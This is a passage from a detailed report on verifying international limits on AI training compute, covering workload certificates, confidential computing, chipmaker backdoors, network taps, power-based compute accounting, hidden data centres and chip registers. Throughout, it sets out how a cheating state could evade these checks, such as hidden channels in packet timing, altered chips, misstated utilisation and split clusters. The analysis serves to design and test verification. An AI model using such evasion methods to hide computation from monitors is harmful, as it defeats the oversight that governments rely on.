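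The Verifier could also add up chip time. The 10,000 chips in the example have 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If the Prover says that they ran almost continuously but its certificates account for only 14 million, 7.6 million are missing. At 40 per cent utilisation, that is about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train an undeclared model just above the threshold. This check requires the Verifier to know how many chips there are, which it cannot learn from the certificates.

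Another way to cheat is to mix a few altered chips into the cluster. These could exchange data without logging it, or an altered ordinary processor could send unlogged instructions to genuine AI chips. Baker and colleagues propose that every chip require a certificate from each chip it works with and list those chips in the record of the job. The ordinary processors in the cluster therefore need the same security features as the AI chips.

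A limited version of workload certificates already exists as open-source software. The comprehensive version is only a design. Its hardest part is checking the declaration, because nobody has yet shown how system software could reliably recognise weights and data if the Prover writes its code to disguise them.

### Oxford's first route

Harack and colleagues describe two routes to verifiable confidential computing. The first uses features that leading chips already have. Inspectors from both sides examine the hardware in the Prover's data centre and in the neutral one, and check that neither data centre has an unmonitored connection to the outside. The chips in the Prover's data centre attest to the code they run and issue commitments to the inputs, the outputs and any code the Prover wants to keep hidden. The later tests in the neutral data centre also run under confidential computing.

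The main advantage of this approach is that nobody has to design a new chip. The tests also work on the actual data, so the Verifier does not have to guess what a computation is from its electricity use. The Prover keeps control of its own machines and could use the same system to prove compliance with domestic law.

The scheme covers only what happens inside the two buildings. Harack and colleagues say it is not sufficient by itself for a model that uses the Internet as it works, because data can then leave or enter in ways that may be impossible to check. This is a serious limitation because so many AI systems search the web or operate other software. Someone who measures a chip's power use a thousand times a second can also extract data from it, even while confidential computing is on.

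The larger difficulty is that, under a treaty, these features would have to withstand attacks by the chips' owner, which may have a national laboratory and several months to work on the chips. Companies designed the features mainly to protect cloud customers from the cloud company's staff and software, and a cloud company has little reason to take its own chips apart. NVIDIA did not intend the Hopper version to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Harack and colleagues therefore propose surrounding the chips with cameras and other sensors that detect tampering.

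Researchers have repeatedly broken confidential-computing products already on the market. Manufacturers look for flaws and fix them where they can, but Baker and colleagues see a sign that too few outsiders are looking in a 2025 report, in which Intel said its own staff had found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities it discovered the year before. Academic specialists told them that chip companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to attack their products. NVIDIA had no reward programme for people who report flaws, and companies that have one rarely offer more than $100,000. A government that wanted to keep a flaw for its own use could easily pay more.

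A security practitioner's blog post, *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, argues that such attacks do not refute the idea. Its example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from Apple's devices. Each server attests to the software it is running, Apple publishes every version for inspection, and the user's device accepts or rejects the server. This shows that attestation can work on a commercial scale. But Apple is responsible for both the servers and the devices, so its customers still have to trust Apple. Rival states would not trust a common supplier in that way.

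### Trusting whoever made the chip

If a Chinese data centre used chips from Huawei, a Chinese company, the United States would have to consider whether Huawei had helped to conceal forbidden work. Switching to chips from NVIDIA, an American company, would mean that China had to consider whether the chips were passing on secrets.

A dishonest chipmaker could put a backdoor in the design, so that every chip has it, or alter only some of the chips during manufacture. It could also build the chips correctly but keep copies of their private keys. A Prover with a copy of a key could sign false reports on any computer, and no examination of the chip would reveal it.

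A leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. An engineer can photograph the top layer with a scanning microscope, remove it, and repeat this for each layer below, but there is no known way to prove that another chip is identical to the one destroyed.

Destroying a random sample of chips helps against some forms of cheating. The sampling formula for training segments also applies here. If 1 per cent of the chips have been altered, and the examiners always recognise an altered chip, taking apart 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding one. At $30,000 per chip, that costs $9 million, which a state can afford. If only one chip among 10,000 has been altered, the same sample has a 3 per cent chance of including it. Harack and colleagues point out that one altered chip may be enough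 if it sits inside a trusted group of chips and can read their unencrypted data.

The parties could instead watch the chips being made. That would mean letting a rival into the design process at NVIDIA and the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Both companies' lead depends partly on trade secrets, which their governments regard as a security matter. Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance unless someone finds a way to verify production without exposing those secrets.

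Engineers can reliably image a simpler chip with a single layer and much larger features, so two rivals could both examine one. But such a chip would be much slower than a leading AI chip.

### How far the remedies have got

Baker and colleagues propose a remedy in which the designer discloses the relevant parts of the design, the Verifier confirms that the chips match it, and experts then search it for flaws. To confirm the match, engineers strip a sample of chips layer by layer, reconstruct the circuits from images of the layers, and compare them with the design file, which describes in a specialised language what the hardware should do.

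| Part to check | Proposed remedy | State of the work in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical layout | Strip and scan sample chips, then compare them with the design file | Industry already reverse-engineers chips, but comparing a scanned AI chip with its design file remains an open problem |
| Security circuits | Put an open, heavily examined design in every AI chip | Open-source designs exist for some parts, but leading AI chips have yet to adopt what a treaty would need |
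| System software | Use a small program and prove mathematically that it meets its specification | Engineers have done this for one small operating system, seL4, but funding for such work has been limited |
| Keys | Create them securely and revoke any the maker controls | Revocation is routine, but creating keys on hardware from an untrusted designer is harder |

A modern chip may have up to 100 layers, so stripping a single chip layer by layer is slow. Baker and colleagues suggest stripping many copies at the same time, each down to a different layer, and scanning only the security circuits. Scanning only those circuits would also limit what the designer has to disclose. However, the Verifier must then confirm that the rest of the chip really depends on them, because the maker could include flawless security circuits that control nothing.

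To avoid reconstructing the circuits, the Verifier could rerun the designer's software, which turns the design file into a layout, and compare the result with the chip. That software can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for one design, and it may not produce exactly the same layout twice. Even a perfect match would show only that the chip follows its design, so experts would still have to establish that the design contains no backdoor.

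The software looks more manageable. Linux has millions of lines of code, and people have found more than a thousand vulnerabilities in it in recent years. A system that only had to support AI work and its verification could omit most of that code. Small open-source hypervisors, the programs that keep virtual machines apart, have tens of thousands of lines. One security expert told Baker and colleagues that, after extensive auditing, such a program would be suitable even when the stakes are very high.

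Companies may object to any disclosure. Baker and colleagues reply that companies may have less to lose than they think, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs. This argument is reasonable for designs a rival already has, but it will not persuade a company to disclose new ones.

### Existing chips or new ones

Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could ultimately leave the smallest margins of error, because every other technical method infers from outside what a chip did. They do not expect these features to be robust enough in the current or next generation of chips. Makers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, so a serious flaw could mean replacing millions of chips. Replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

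Harack and colleagues base their first route on existing security features, but they do not assume these features are secure. They warn that a state with strong cyber forces might find and exploit flaws in confidential computing, and the first item on their list of useful research is how well it resists very sophisticated attacks. To add new features, someone would have to design them, persuade companies such as NVIDIA and Huawei to include them, and convince rival states that they had no hidden purpose. Chips with the new features would then need several years to become a meaningful part of the world's stock. Harack and colleagues think separate monitoring devices could be ready in as little as several months of focused effort. MIRI also favours confidential computing on existing hardware over approaches that need entirely new chips, because it is closer to being ready.

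Neither report treats the chips already on sale as proven, though Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about them. If these chips are secure enough, the first Oxford route could start soon, without waiting for new ones. If Baker and colleagues are right to distrust them, that route needs new chips, which Harack and colleagues doubt anyone can deliver in time. Baker and colleagues accept that existing features may be good enough, and that states could begin with other methods while better chips are being developed.

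Baker and colleagues propose having very capable attackers test the chips' security, first in pilot programmes and then through an international contest or attacks by intelligence agencies. A successful attack would prove that a chip is not secure, while a failed one would be weaker evidence that it is. This is particularly true if an intelligence agency ran the test, since an agency that found a flaw might keep it secret. For new chips, a team could convincingly demonstrate that tampering is detectable by comparing scans of a leading-edge chip with its design file and finding a small alteration planted by another team.

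Old chips without security features would remain a problem even as the total number of chips grows. Suppose 4 million chips without a required feature are in use when makers introduce it, and the world's stock then doubles every year. After three years the old chips would be only an eighth of the total, but there would still be 4 million of them, enough for 400 clusters as large as the one in the example. States would have to scrap them, wait for them to wear out or monitor them in some other way.

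Some researchers now try to avoid the need for trusted chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose making the commitments in devices on the wires that connect a cluster to the outside world. The tests still have to run on a computer, and its maker could cheat too. In a working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya suggests that the parties repeat the computations on several different trusted systems. A cheater would then have to compromise all of them in the same way, which is much harder than hiding a flaw in one.

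## Monitoring devices attached to AI data centres

A device on the wires can be far simpler than the chips it monitors. Baker and colleagues point out that security features inside an AI chip compete with the chip's main function. Strengthening them may mean delaying the chip, slowing it down or changing who manufactures it, and chip companies have commercial reasons to refuse. Engineers can design a separate device for security alone and attach it to chips already in use, including chips whose own security features nobody trusts.

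Harack and colleagues add that most of these devices can be made on older production lines, whose simpler chips both sides can examine. Two rivals could even run a line like this together, which would reveal fewer valuable secrets than opening TSMC's latest line.

The Prover may still fear that the device is a tool for spying or sabotage, and the Verifier may fear that the Prover has tampered with it. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use one open design and keep it as simple as possible. The Prover could scan the devices, take apart a random sample and keep them all off the Internet. Keeping them offline would make it hard for the devices to send secrets to the Verifier, or for the Verifier to command thousands of them to disrupt the chips. The Verifier could buy from suppliers it trusts and seal each device in a case that would reveal tampering. But even a dedicated security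 device can fail. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification.

### How a network tap works

A network tap copies the data passing along a link without interrupting it. On an optical fibre, a splitter can divert part of the light into the tap while the rest carries on. Naci Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, describes a procedure in which the tap only collects evidence, and more complicated machines analyse it later:

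1. The Prover declares what its cluster is doing, including the code, data and models.
2. The tap copies the traffic on a link, or a random sample of it.
3. The tap hashes the contents, adds the time and signs the record. The Verifier gets the hashes but not the contents.
4. The Prover keeps the original data, or enough information to reproduce it.
5. Later, the Verifier picks some of the hashes and the Prover supplies the matching data to a secure cluster, such as the neutral data centre. Machines there hash the data again and check whether the declared work would have produced it.

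The Prover can put its own splitter on the cable that carries the hashes to the Verifier. This lets the Prover see every bit that leaves and recompute the hashes from its own data. Cankaya thinks this could remove the need for a processor that both sides trust, at least at first.

The hashes have to be long enough that two different packets of data almost never share one. If there are N possible hashes, the first accidental match comes on average after about

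√(πN / 2) packets

*Network Traffic Hashing*, a report on bench tests by the Sheffield hardware engineering firm Amodo, estimates how soon two different packets would produce the same hash by chance on a link that carries 400 gigabits per second. Such a link can carry up to 595 million packets a second when the packets are as small as possible. At that rate, a match would occur after about nine seconds with 64-bit hashes and after about 1,200 years with 128-bit hashes.

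The Prover must also be able to reproduce the data behind each hash. Cankaya considers it feasible to store everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world. The traffic among the chips is far too large to store. At 100 gigabytes a second, a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds. The Prover could try to regenerate the data by repeating the computation, but a re-run that differs in one rounded digit gives a completely different hash. Cankaya therefore suggests that the taps between chips store small samples of the data itself. In its discussion, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes sampling links so that the Prover cannot predict which link will be sampled next or when.

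The comparison with the declared work is the least developed step. Baker and colleagues propose that the taps record some of the kernels, the small programs that specify a chip's calculations. Trusted hardware would re-run a sample of them to check that each instruction does what the Verifier thinks it does. The Verifier could then predict from the declared code which kernels and data should appear, or try to reconstruct the code from what the taps recorded. Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem, because the analysis has to show that the cluster ran the declared code and nothing else.

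A tap that could also send data would allow a different test. It could fill most of the cluster's memory with random numbers and then request them back. If the chips returned every number, they had little memory left for a hidden model at that moment.

### What the taps miss

Taps can sit at several places in a data centre. Cankaya's estimates suggest that they get more expensive and difficult further in.

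| Position of the tap | What it records | Estimated cost as a share of the data centre | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the building | Prompts, answers and instructions | Less than 0.01% | Hidden messages in packet timing and headers |
| Links to storage | Which data and models the chips load and save | 0.3–0.5% | The fibres may not have enough light to spare |
| Optical links between groups of chips | Samples of the calculation itself | 0.2–1.5% | Traffic within each group stays unseen |
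| Copper links inside a rack | More detailed samples | High | Makers of switches or signal equipment must cooperate |

Monitoring traffic at the edge of the building is cheap because so little data crosses it. Cankaya estimates that 256 chips of the H100's generation would produce about 385,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Each token travels in a message of about 250 bytes, so the total is 0.77 gigabits per second. On the same assumptions, the 10,000 chips in the earlier example would send about 30 gigabits per second, less than a tenth of what one fast link can carry. For a data centre with 200,000 chips, Cankaya estimates that the monitoring hardware would cost $885,000, even with capacity for 100 times the estimated traffic. xAI's Colossus 1, a comparable site, cost about $9.3 billion.

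If these taps captured everything, the Verifier would in principle need no others, because the Prover has to send instructions in and get results out. But a cheat could hide messages in the timing of packets or in unused parts of their headers. An active tap can limit this by delaying packets and rewriting headers, though Cankaya estimates that a hidden channel of around 100 bits per second would remain. At that rate, getting an 800-gigabyte model out would take about 2,000 years, but the channel could carry nearly 100 megabytes in 90 days, which is plenty for secret prompts and short answers. Nobody has yet tested the estimate on real traffic, and Cankaya calls this the most important unknown about relying on edge taps alone.

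Edge taps also depend on data having no other way out of the building. Harack and colleagues observe that transmitters keep getting smaller and that a small drone might bring one in. Inspectors would have to establish that nothing inside can send an unmonitored signal.

Taps inside the building would provide a second line of defence, but each would miss traffic that stays below its level of the network. If the 10,000 chips sit eight to a server, taps between servers miss the traffic among the eight chips in each server. Newer designs widen this gap. NVIDIA's NVL72 connects 72 chips by copper within one rack, and more than 9,000 of Google's chips can exchange data without any traffic leaving their group. Cankaya warns that a leading company could complete an entire training run inside such a group without any traffic crossing a tap.

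A splitter does not work on copper cables. Tapping them would require modifying the switches that connect the chips, or inserting a device that reads the signal and sends it on. Cankaya expects either option to take at least a year before manufacturing could start. Tapping an individual chip is harder still because, as Baker and colleagues note, its memory sits in the same package and NVIDIA's fastest links are proprietary. The most revealing taps therefore need the chip industry's help, which removes much of the advantage of using separate devices.

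Encryption is another problem, because a tap on an encrypted link records only scrambled data. Confidential computing, the basis of the first Oxford route, encrypts some of the same traffic. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover share its keys within hardware it can supervise, or use confidential computing only for occasional tests on a few machines. A state that wanted to use both methods would have to plan for this from the start.

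### Oxford's second route and sealed enclosures

Harack and colleagues build their second route to verifiable confidential computing on this kind of hardware. Both sides check the networking equipment, which makes cryptographic commitments to all the traffic, and the neutral data centre later tests the data, as in their first route. The AI chips do not have to certify anything. Inspections and monitoring ensure that the building contains no other networking equipment. Networking and cryptographic commitments are mature technologies, but Harack and colleagues say that many questions remain about how difficult, expensive and slow it would be to use them this way on a large scale. A data centre could also use both routes at once, so that a flaw in the chips would not by itself defeat the network equipment.

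Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are a closely related family of designs. James Petrie and colleagues proposed an early version in 2024, which emphasised a tamper-proof server that would lock itself if its monitoring devices detected a violation. Baker and colleagues say that a 2025 proposal by Petrie and Aarne is closer to their own plan for network taps. The main attraction of the early design, as Harack and colleagues point out, is that the AI chip stays outside the part of the system that everyone has to trust, so chipmakers can make it as fast and complicated as they like. But the lock could also be used to attack a rival by shutting down its servers, so Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve its use.

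All of these designs need enclosures to stop the Prover from rewiring the equipment. A tamper-resistant enclosure makes interference slow and expensive, while a tamper-evident one makes it hard to hide. Harack and colleagues consider both very difficult to achieve against a state with time and money. One technique relies on tiny random differences within a material, which nobody can reproduce. The enclosure's response to a signal depends on those differences, and opening the enclosure changes the response.

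Cameras, acoustic sensors and electromagnetic sensors could monitor the equipment between inspections, although Harack and colleagues warn that the recordings can create new weaknesses. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors read their instruments on site while the owner supervises, as nuclear inspectors do. The owner could also open a random sample of the instruments to look for unauthorised functions.

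An enclosure might surround one server, a shipping container full of servers or a whole data centre. The choice affects how much traffic the taps have to handle. By Cankaya's figures, a server's share of the traffic leaving the building is about three megabytes a second, while its links to other servers may carry 100 gigabytes a second. Enclosing the whole data centre therefore makes the network equipment much easier to build, but inspectors have to search everything inside for hidden connections. An enclosure around one server is quicker to inspect, but a large cluster needs more than a thousand such enclosures.

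Harack and colleagues recommend research on data centres in containers, which might help protect military secrets. Inspectors could check a container, and an army could then move it to an undisclosed location. The Verifier would continue to monitor what the chips compute without knowing where they are. It would also have to be sure that nobody opened the container after it left.

### From electricity use to calculation done

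Analog sensors measure power use, temperature or other physical traces of computing. They work on encrypted systems, and they reveal little about the data as long as they do not take readings too often. Baker and colleagues use them for compute accounting, which looks for work that the Prover has left out:

unexplained compute = measured total − declared compute that passed its checks

Re-execution confirms that the declared work is genuine, and the sensors show how much other work the chips could have done. But no simple formula converts a power reading into FLOP, because an AI chip's utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job, the hardware and the quality of the code.

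Baker and colleagues suggest three ways round this. The simplest is to count chip-hours, using an electricity meter on each server to see when its chips are active. The Verifier assumes that the Prover works efficiently and calculates how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × best realistic utilisation)

In the example, each chip can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. At 40 per cent utilisation, 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP requires about 21.5 million chip-hours, almost exactly the number available. The false claim of 25 per cent utilisation described earlier would account for only about 13 million chip-hours, and the Verifier would ask about the other 8 million.

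The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. If the Verifier assumes 40 per cent and the Prover secretly reaches 50 per cent, the Prover can finish the declared work early and do another 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP unnoticed. If the Verifier assumes 50 per cent to be safe, an honest Prover running at 40 per cent appears to have more than 4 million chip-hours it cannot explain. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier could help an honest Prover run its chips more efficiently, perhaps with compensation.

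Another method converts power into calculation:

total FLOP = ∫ P(t) × E(t) dt

P is the power in watts, and E is the number of FLOP the chips perform per joule. Suppose each of the 10,000 chips draws 700 watts and performs 5.7 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. Together they draw 7 megawatts and use about 5.4 × 10^13 joules in 90 days, which gives 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

But E changes with the type of arithmetic, the amount of data the chip fetches from memory, the temperature and the clock speed. When Meta trained Llama 3, even the time of day changed the chips' output by 1 or 2 per cent. The same power reading may therefore fit one amount of training or a different amount of inference. Baker and colleagues show how a Prover could exploit this to hide work. Suppose the readings from server 1 fit either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and those from server 2 fit either 200 of A or 100 of B. The Prover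 declares 100 of A on server 1 and 100 of B on server 2, but actually runs 200 of B on server 1 and 200 of A on server 2, so half the work stays hidden. The Verifier can prevent this by requiring the Prover to run each job on the server that does it best.

During training, chips often recalculate intermediate results because that is quicker than fetching them from memory, so they perform more FLOP than the model strictly needs. The parties would have to agree on a limit to this recalculation, or the Prover could pass off hidden work as part of it. Inference does not normally involve recalculation, so the power method suits it better.

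As an alternative to estimating FLOP, the Verifier could run the declared job on similar hardware, record how its power use rises and falls, and look for the same pattern in the data centre. Only chip-hours that match a verified job would count as explained. A Prover might be able to run the job in fewer chip-hours without changing the pattern. Baker and colleagues think someone should test whether this is possible.

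A Prover could also overstate its declared work by submitting the same job twice, or by adding useless calculations to its declared code and never performing them. Either would leave room for undeclared work. The Verifier can look for duplicates, but Baker and colleagues expect useless calculations to be harder to detect.

A few ordinary meters can measure a whole data centre's power use, but the total includes cooling and other equipment, which the Verifier has to estimate and subtract. A sensor on every chip would be more precise, but might require redesigning the servers and making millions of sensors. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

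### What a 10 per cent error could hide

If the sensors measure total compute to within 10 per cent, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP could go unaccounted for in a run of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is less than a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the example, so the Prover could not use it to train a forbidden model from scratch.

The margin grows with the number of chips and accumulates over time. A state with 100,000 chips would have a margin of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP over the same 90 days, enough for three models above the threshold. A state with 10,000 chips that hid 10 per cent of its work in each of four successive periods would accumulate about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, all of which it could spend on one model. The Verifier therefore has to add up the margins across periods instead of passing each period separately.

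Adding sensors would reduce independent errors but not errors shared by every server. If 1,250 servers each had a meter with an independent error of 10 per cent, the errors would mostly cancel out and the total would be accurate to about 0.3 per cent. If the Verifier instead overestimated the power that the declared work needs by 10 per cent on every server, the estimated total would also be 10 per cent too high. A Prover looking for spare compute would try to create a shared error of this kind.

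Baker and colleagues conclude that these devices are suitable when leaving a small fraction of compute undeclared does little harm. They expect this to be the case more often early in an agreement, because over time better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model and the world's supply of compute grows. Even early on, 3 × 10^24 FLOP could be enough for a great deal of extra training on an existing model. Sensors with this accuracy could support a limit on large new models, but not a ban on modifying old ones.

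### Ordinary work in the same buildings

AI chips also run physics simulations, drug searches and other programs that an agreement might not cover. A Prover could hide training by labelling it a "weather forecast" if the Verifier accepted the label without checking. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover move these other programs to ordinary processors, or show the Verifier everything if the work is not sensitive.

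The Verifier could also check the work much as it would check AI training. For a simulation, it would re-run the calculation between two saved states, and for a drug search, it would repeat the analysis of some randomly chosen molecules. Cryptocurrency mining is even easier to check because anyone can verify the output quickly. A claim can also look suspicious before it is checked. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that says it has spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

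Patterns of traffic or power might give only rough evidence of what type of work the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that traffic within a server can be used to distinguish training from inference, since both divide a model among several chips. They also think looking for jobs that occupy thousands of chips would be of little use, because a state could break one large job into many that look harmless. The direction of the data is a more promising sign, because inference passes results from the chips holding a model's early layers to those holding later ones, whereas training also sends corrections back. Enforcing one-way traffic would probably require custom network equipment, and Scher and Thiergart do not know how easily a Prover could fake it.

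### What engineers have built so far

Amodo bench-tested one part of a tap, the hashing. One machine generated artificial traffic and sent it over a 400-gigabit link to a 32-core server, which hashed it. Every hash function the engineers tried kept up with 9,000-byte packets, a size that AI data centres often use. All but one kept up with 1,500-byte packets, and none kept up with the smallest packets. The engineers also tried one of NVIDIA's programmable network processors as a possible replacement for the server, but its hashing hardware levelled off at about 162 gigabits per second.

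A server for each link would be impractical in a cluster with 10,000 links, so Amodo expects some plans to need FPGAs (chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture) or custom chips. Cankaya estimates that an FPGA costing about $5,000 could do the job, and notes that the German stock exchange already uses dozens of FPGA-based devices to record traffic. Amodo has not yet built its FPGA version. Data centres were also starting to use links of 1,600 gigabits per second in 2026, and Amodo says hashing at that speed is still difficult.

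The fastest functions in the test are also a poor fit for Cankaya's plan because they need a secret key, which the Verifier's device would hold. The Prover needs that key to recompute the hashes and check what the tap is sending, but a Prover with the key might be able to construct different data with the same hash. A slower function that needs no key would avoid this problem.

Two larger projects were under way in 2026, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR, the statistical test for inference, on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Lucid's project should reveal more about security, because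 the attackers do not work for the company. Amodo's announcement gives no accuracy or cost figures for either project.

Tom Milton (2026) estimates in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that only about 15 engineers worldwide work full-time on this technology, and that total spending on it has been below £15 million. Milton runs Amodo and acknowledges a commercial interest in more funding. The spending estimate is still plausible, because known grants for such hardware total a similar amount.

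Harack and colleagues estimated that such devices might take as little as several months of focused effort. More than a year later, the work had reached bench tests and pilots. The estimate could still be right, because the 15 engineers involved were spread over several projects. It is most believable for electricity meters, which already exist, and for taps at the edge of a building, which could use parts that are on sale now. Cankaya estimates that taps inside copper-wired racks would take over a year, and Harack and colleagues themselves allow a few years for verifying rules on data centres as a whole. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied on equipment for checking the missiles that left a Soviet factory, and development of that equipment had begun years before the two sides signed.

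Given Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved problems, the hardware might be ready before the methods for interpreting its data. The taps, sensors and tamper-proof enclosures still need to be designed or chosen, but that is largely engineering. It is less clear how long researchers will take to find a reliable way to tell from the taps' records that a cluster ran only the declared work, or to predict how efficiently an unfamiliar program should run. Until they do, a state could install approved devices throughout its data centres and still be unable to convince its rival that the readings rule out a hidden model.

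## Finding hidden data centres and missing chips

Network taps and power meters only help at data centres the Verifier knows about. The Verifier can look for hidden sites using satellite images, heat, electricity supply, and records of construction and purchasing. It can also track AI chips from the few factories that make them to registered owners, and later check at random that the chips are still there. Baker and colleagues rely mainly on tracking chips and treat the search for sites as a supplement. Scher and Thiergart of MIRI largely agree. Whether they are right depends partly on how big a hidden project has to be.

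### The size of a hidden project

Suppose a state wants to match a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, secretly and within a year. That is the research organisation Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. A year is about 31.5 million seconds, so one chip with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40 per cent utilisation performs

10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP

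The state would need about 40,000 of these chips. At 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw 60 megawatts. Some models released since then probably took more computation, and matching a run twice as large would take twice as many chips.

Breaking the treaty in the earlier example would take far less. A run of 10^25 FLOP spread over a year needs only about 800 chips and 1.2 megawatts. Those chips do as much computation in a year as 3,200 chips do in three months, so the project is near the lower edge of what Baker and colleagues set out to detect.

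### Looking for the site

A 60-megawatt data centre uses about as much electricity as 55,000 American homes, so it needs a large grid connection or its own power station. Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove. Satellites could photograph the construction, the power lines and the cooling equipment, and infrared images could show the heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) classes such methods as national technical means, which a state can use with little or no access to the country it suspects. The same category includes customs data on AI hardware and records of large payments. Baker and colleagues add suppliers' records, because a data centre contains many specialised components besides its chips.

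None of this shows what kind of computers a building contains. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts, and that more than 80 per cent of data-centre electricity was used for work other than AI. Those estimates date from 2023 and 2024, and AI's share has surely grown. Still, the images would at best give inspectors a list of suspect buildings to enter.

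A state could also hide a cluster inside a declared data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA, which checks the design of nuclear facilities, sometimes during construction, to make sure they have no hidden rooms or pipes. The state might instead build a separate site underground or underwater. Few companies have built underwater data centres, so hiring one would create witnesses. Scher and Thiergart doubt that electricity use would reveal the site. The US Navy has at least 100 reactors with outputs from tens to low hundreds of megawatts, so a state with similar technology could power a cluster without using the public grid.

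The search gets much harder if the state splits the project up. With eight sites of 5,000 chips, each site would draw 7.5 megawatts, about as much as 7,000 homes. With eighty sites of 500 chips, each would draw about as much as 700 homes. Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000. They expect searching for sites to work mainly if an agreement covers only very large data centres, with more than about 50,000 chips. The 40,000-chip project falls a little below that even at a single site.

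### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart give two further reasons to track chips rather than buildings. First, an AI agreement is mainly concerned with AI chips, and most data centres have none. A rule that opened every data centre above 5 megawatts to inspection would send foreign inspectors into buildings that run classified government networks, just to confirm that they held no AI chips. Second, fewer than 20 factories make the leading chips, so a Verifier could count the chips there instead of searching a whole country for them later.

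In the simplest version, each factory reports the chips it makes and gives each one an identity that is hard to forge. A register records who owns each chip and where it is, and sellers update it after every sale. Inspectors visit random samples of chips throughout their working lives and confirm that discarded chips are destroyed. Cameras monitor the buildings between visits. Scher and Thiergart rate such a register as highly feasible and think it could be ready in under a year. It needs no new chip technology, but states have to let the inspectors in.

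Spot checks need to cover only a small fraction of the registered chips. Suppose the register lists a million chips and a state has moved 40,000 of them, or 4 per cent, to a secret site. By the sampling formula used earlier for training segments, 75 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If the state has moved only 800, inspectors need about 3,700 checks for the same chance. Inspectors have to arrive at short notice, or the owner could bring the chips back for the visit. They also need a rule for broken chips, because a state could report working chips as scrap.

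Baker and colleagues suggest that owners of small quantities of chips could be exempt, which would spare universities and small firms a lot of trouble. An obvious way to cheat would be to split chips among front companies that each stay within the limit. If the limit were 100 chips, a state would need 400 front companies to assemble 40,000 chips, but only eight to assemble 800.

### Chips the register would miss

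Spot checks can reveal that chips are missing from their registered location, but they cannot find chips that were never registered. There are four large sources of unregistered chips.

The first is the stock of chips already sold. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that NVIDIA would ship half a million H100s in 2023 and 1.5 to 2 million in 2024, and sales have continued since. If governments traced 95 per cent of two million H100s, 100,000 would still be missing, enough for two and a half projects the size of Grok 4. Scher and Thiergart expect sales records, national laws and the small number of manufacturers to help locate a significant fraction of existing chips, but that would not be enough. In 2024 they recommended that governments start tracking resales immediately. Each year without tracking adds to the number of chips to trace later.

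Smugglers also have good reason to keep false records or none. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* (2026). Reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each, according to the office of Senator Mike Rounds, cited in Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* (2026). If a chip and its share of a server cost $50,000, the hidden project's 40,000 chips would cost $2 billion, which is about the scale of the alleged smuggling. But no general system tracked chips after export at the time, so this is weak evidence of how well smugglers would do against one. A government would also still have to collect the chips from many private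 buyers.

Chinese factories are a more serious problem for MIRI's argument, because counting chips at the factory works only if inspectors can enter the factories, including those in China. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each were only half as powerful as the chip in the example, that many would supply two and a half hidden projects, and Chinese capacity has probably grown since. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking critical equipment, such as the most advanced lithography machines, could prevent secret chip production for years. But Huawei's suppliers have made chips without those machines, using older equipment that China already has in quantity. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland, 2026) reports that ASML, the Dutch company that makes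 both kinds, still expected about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

China would therefore have to declare its chip factories and open them to inspectors. It might agree if the United States accepted the same terms. Without such access, outsiders could estimate production from equipment sales and satellite images of factories, but a 20 per cent error on 200,000 chips would be 40,000 chips.

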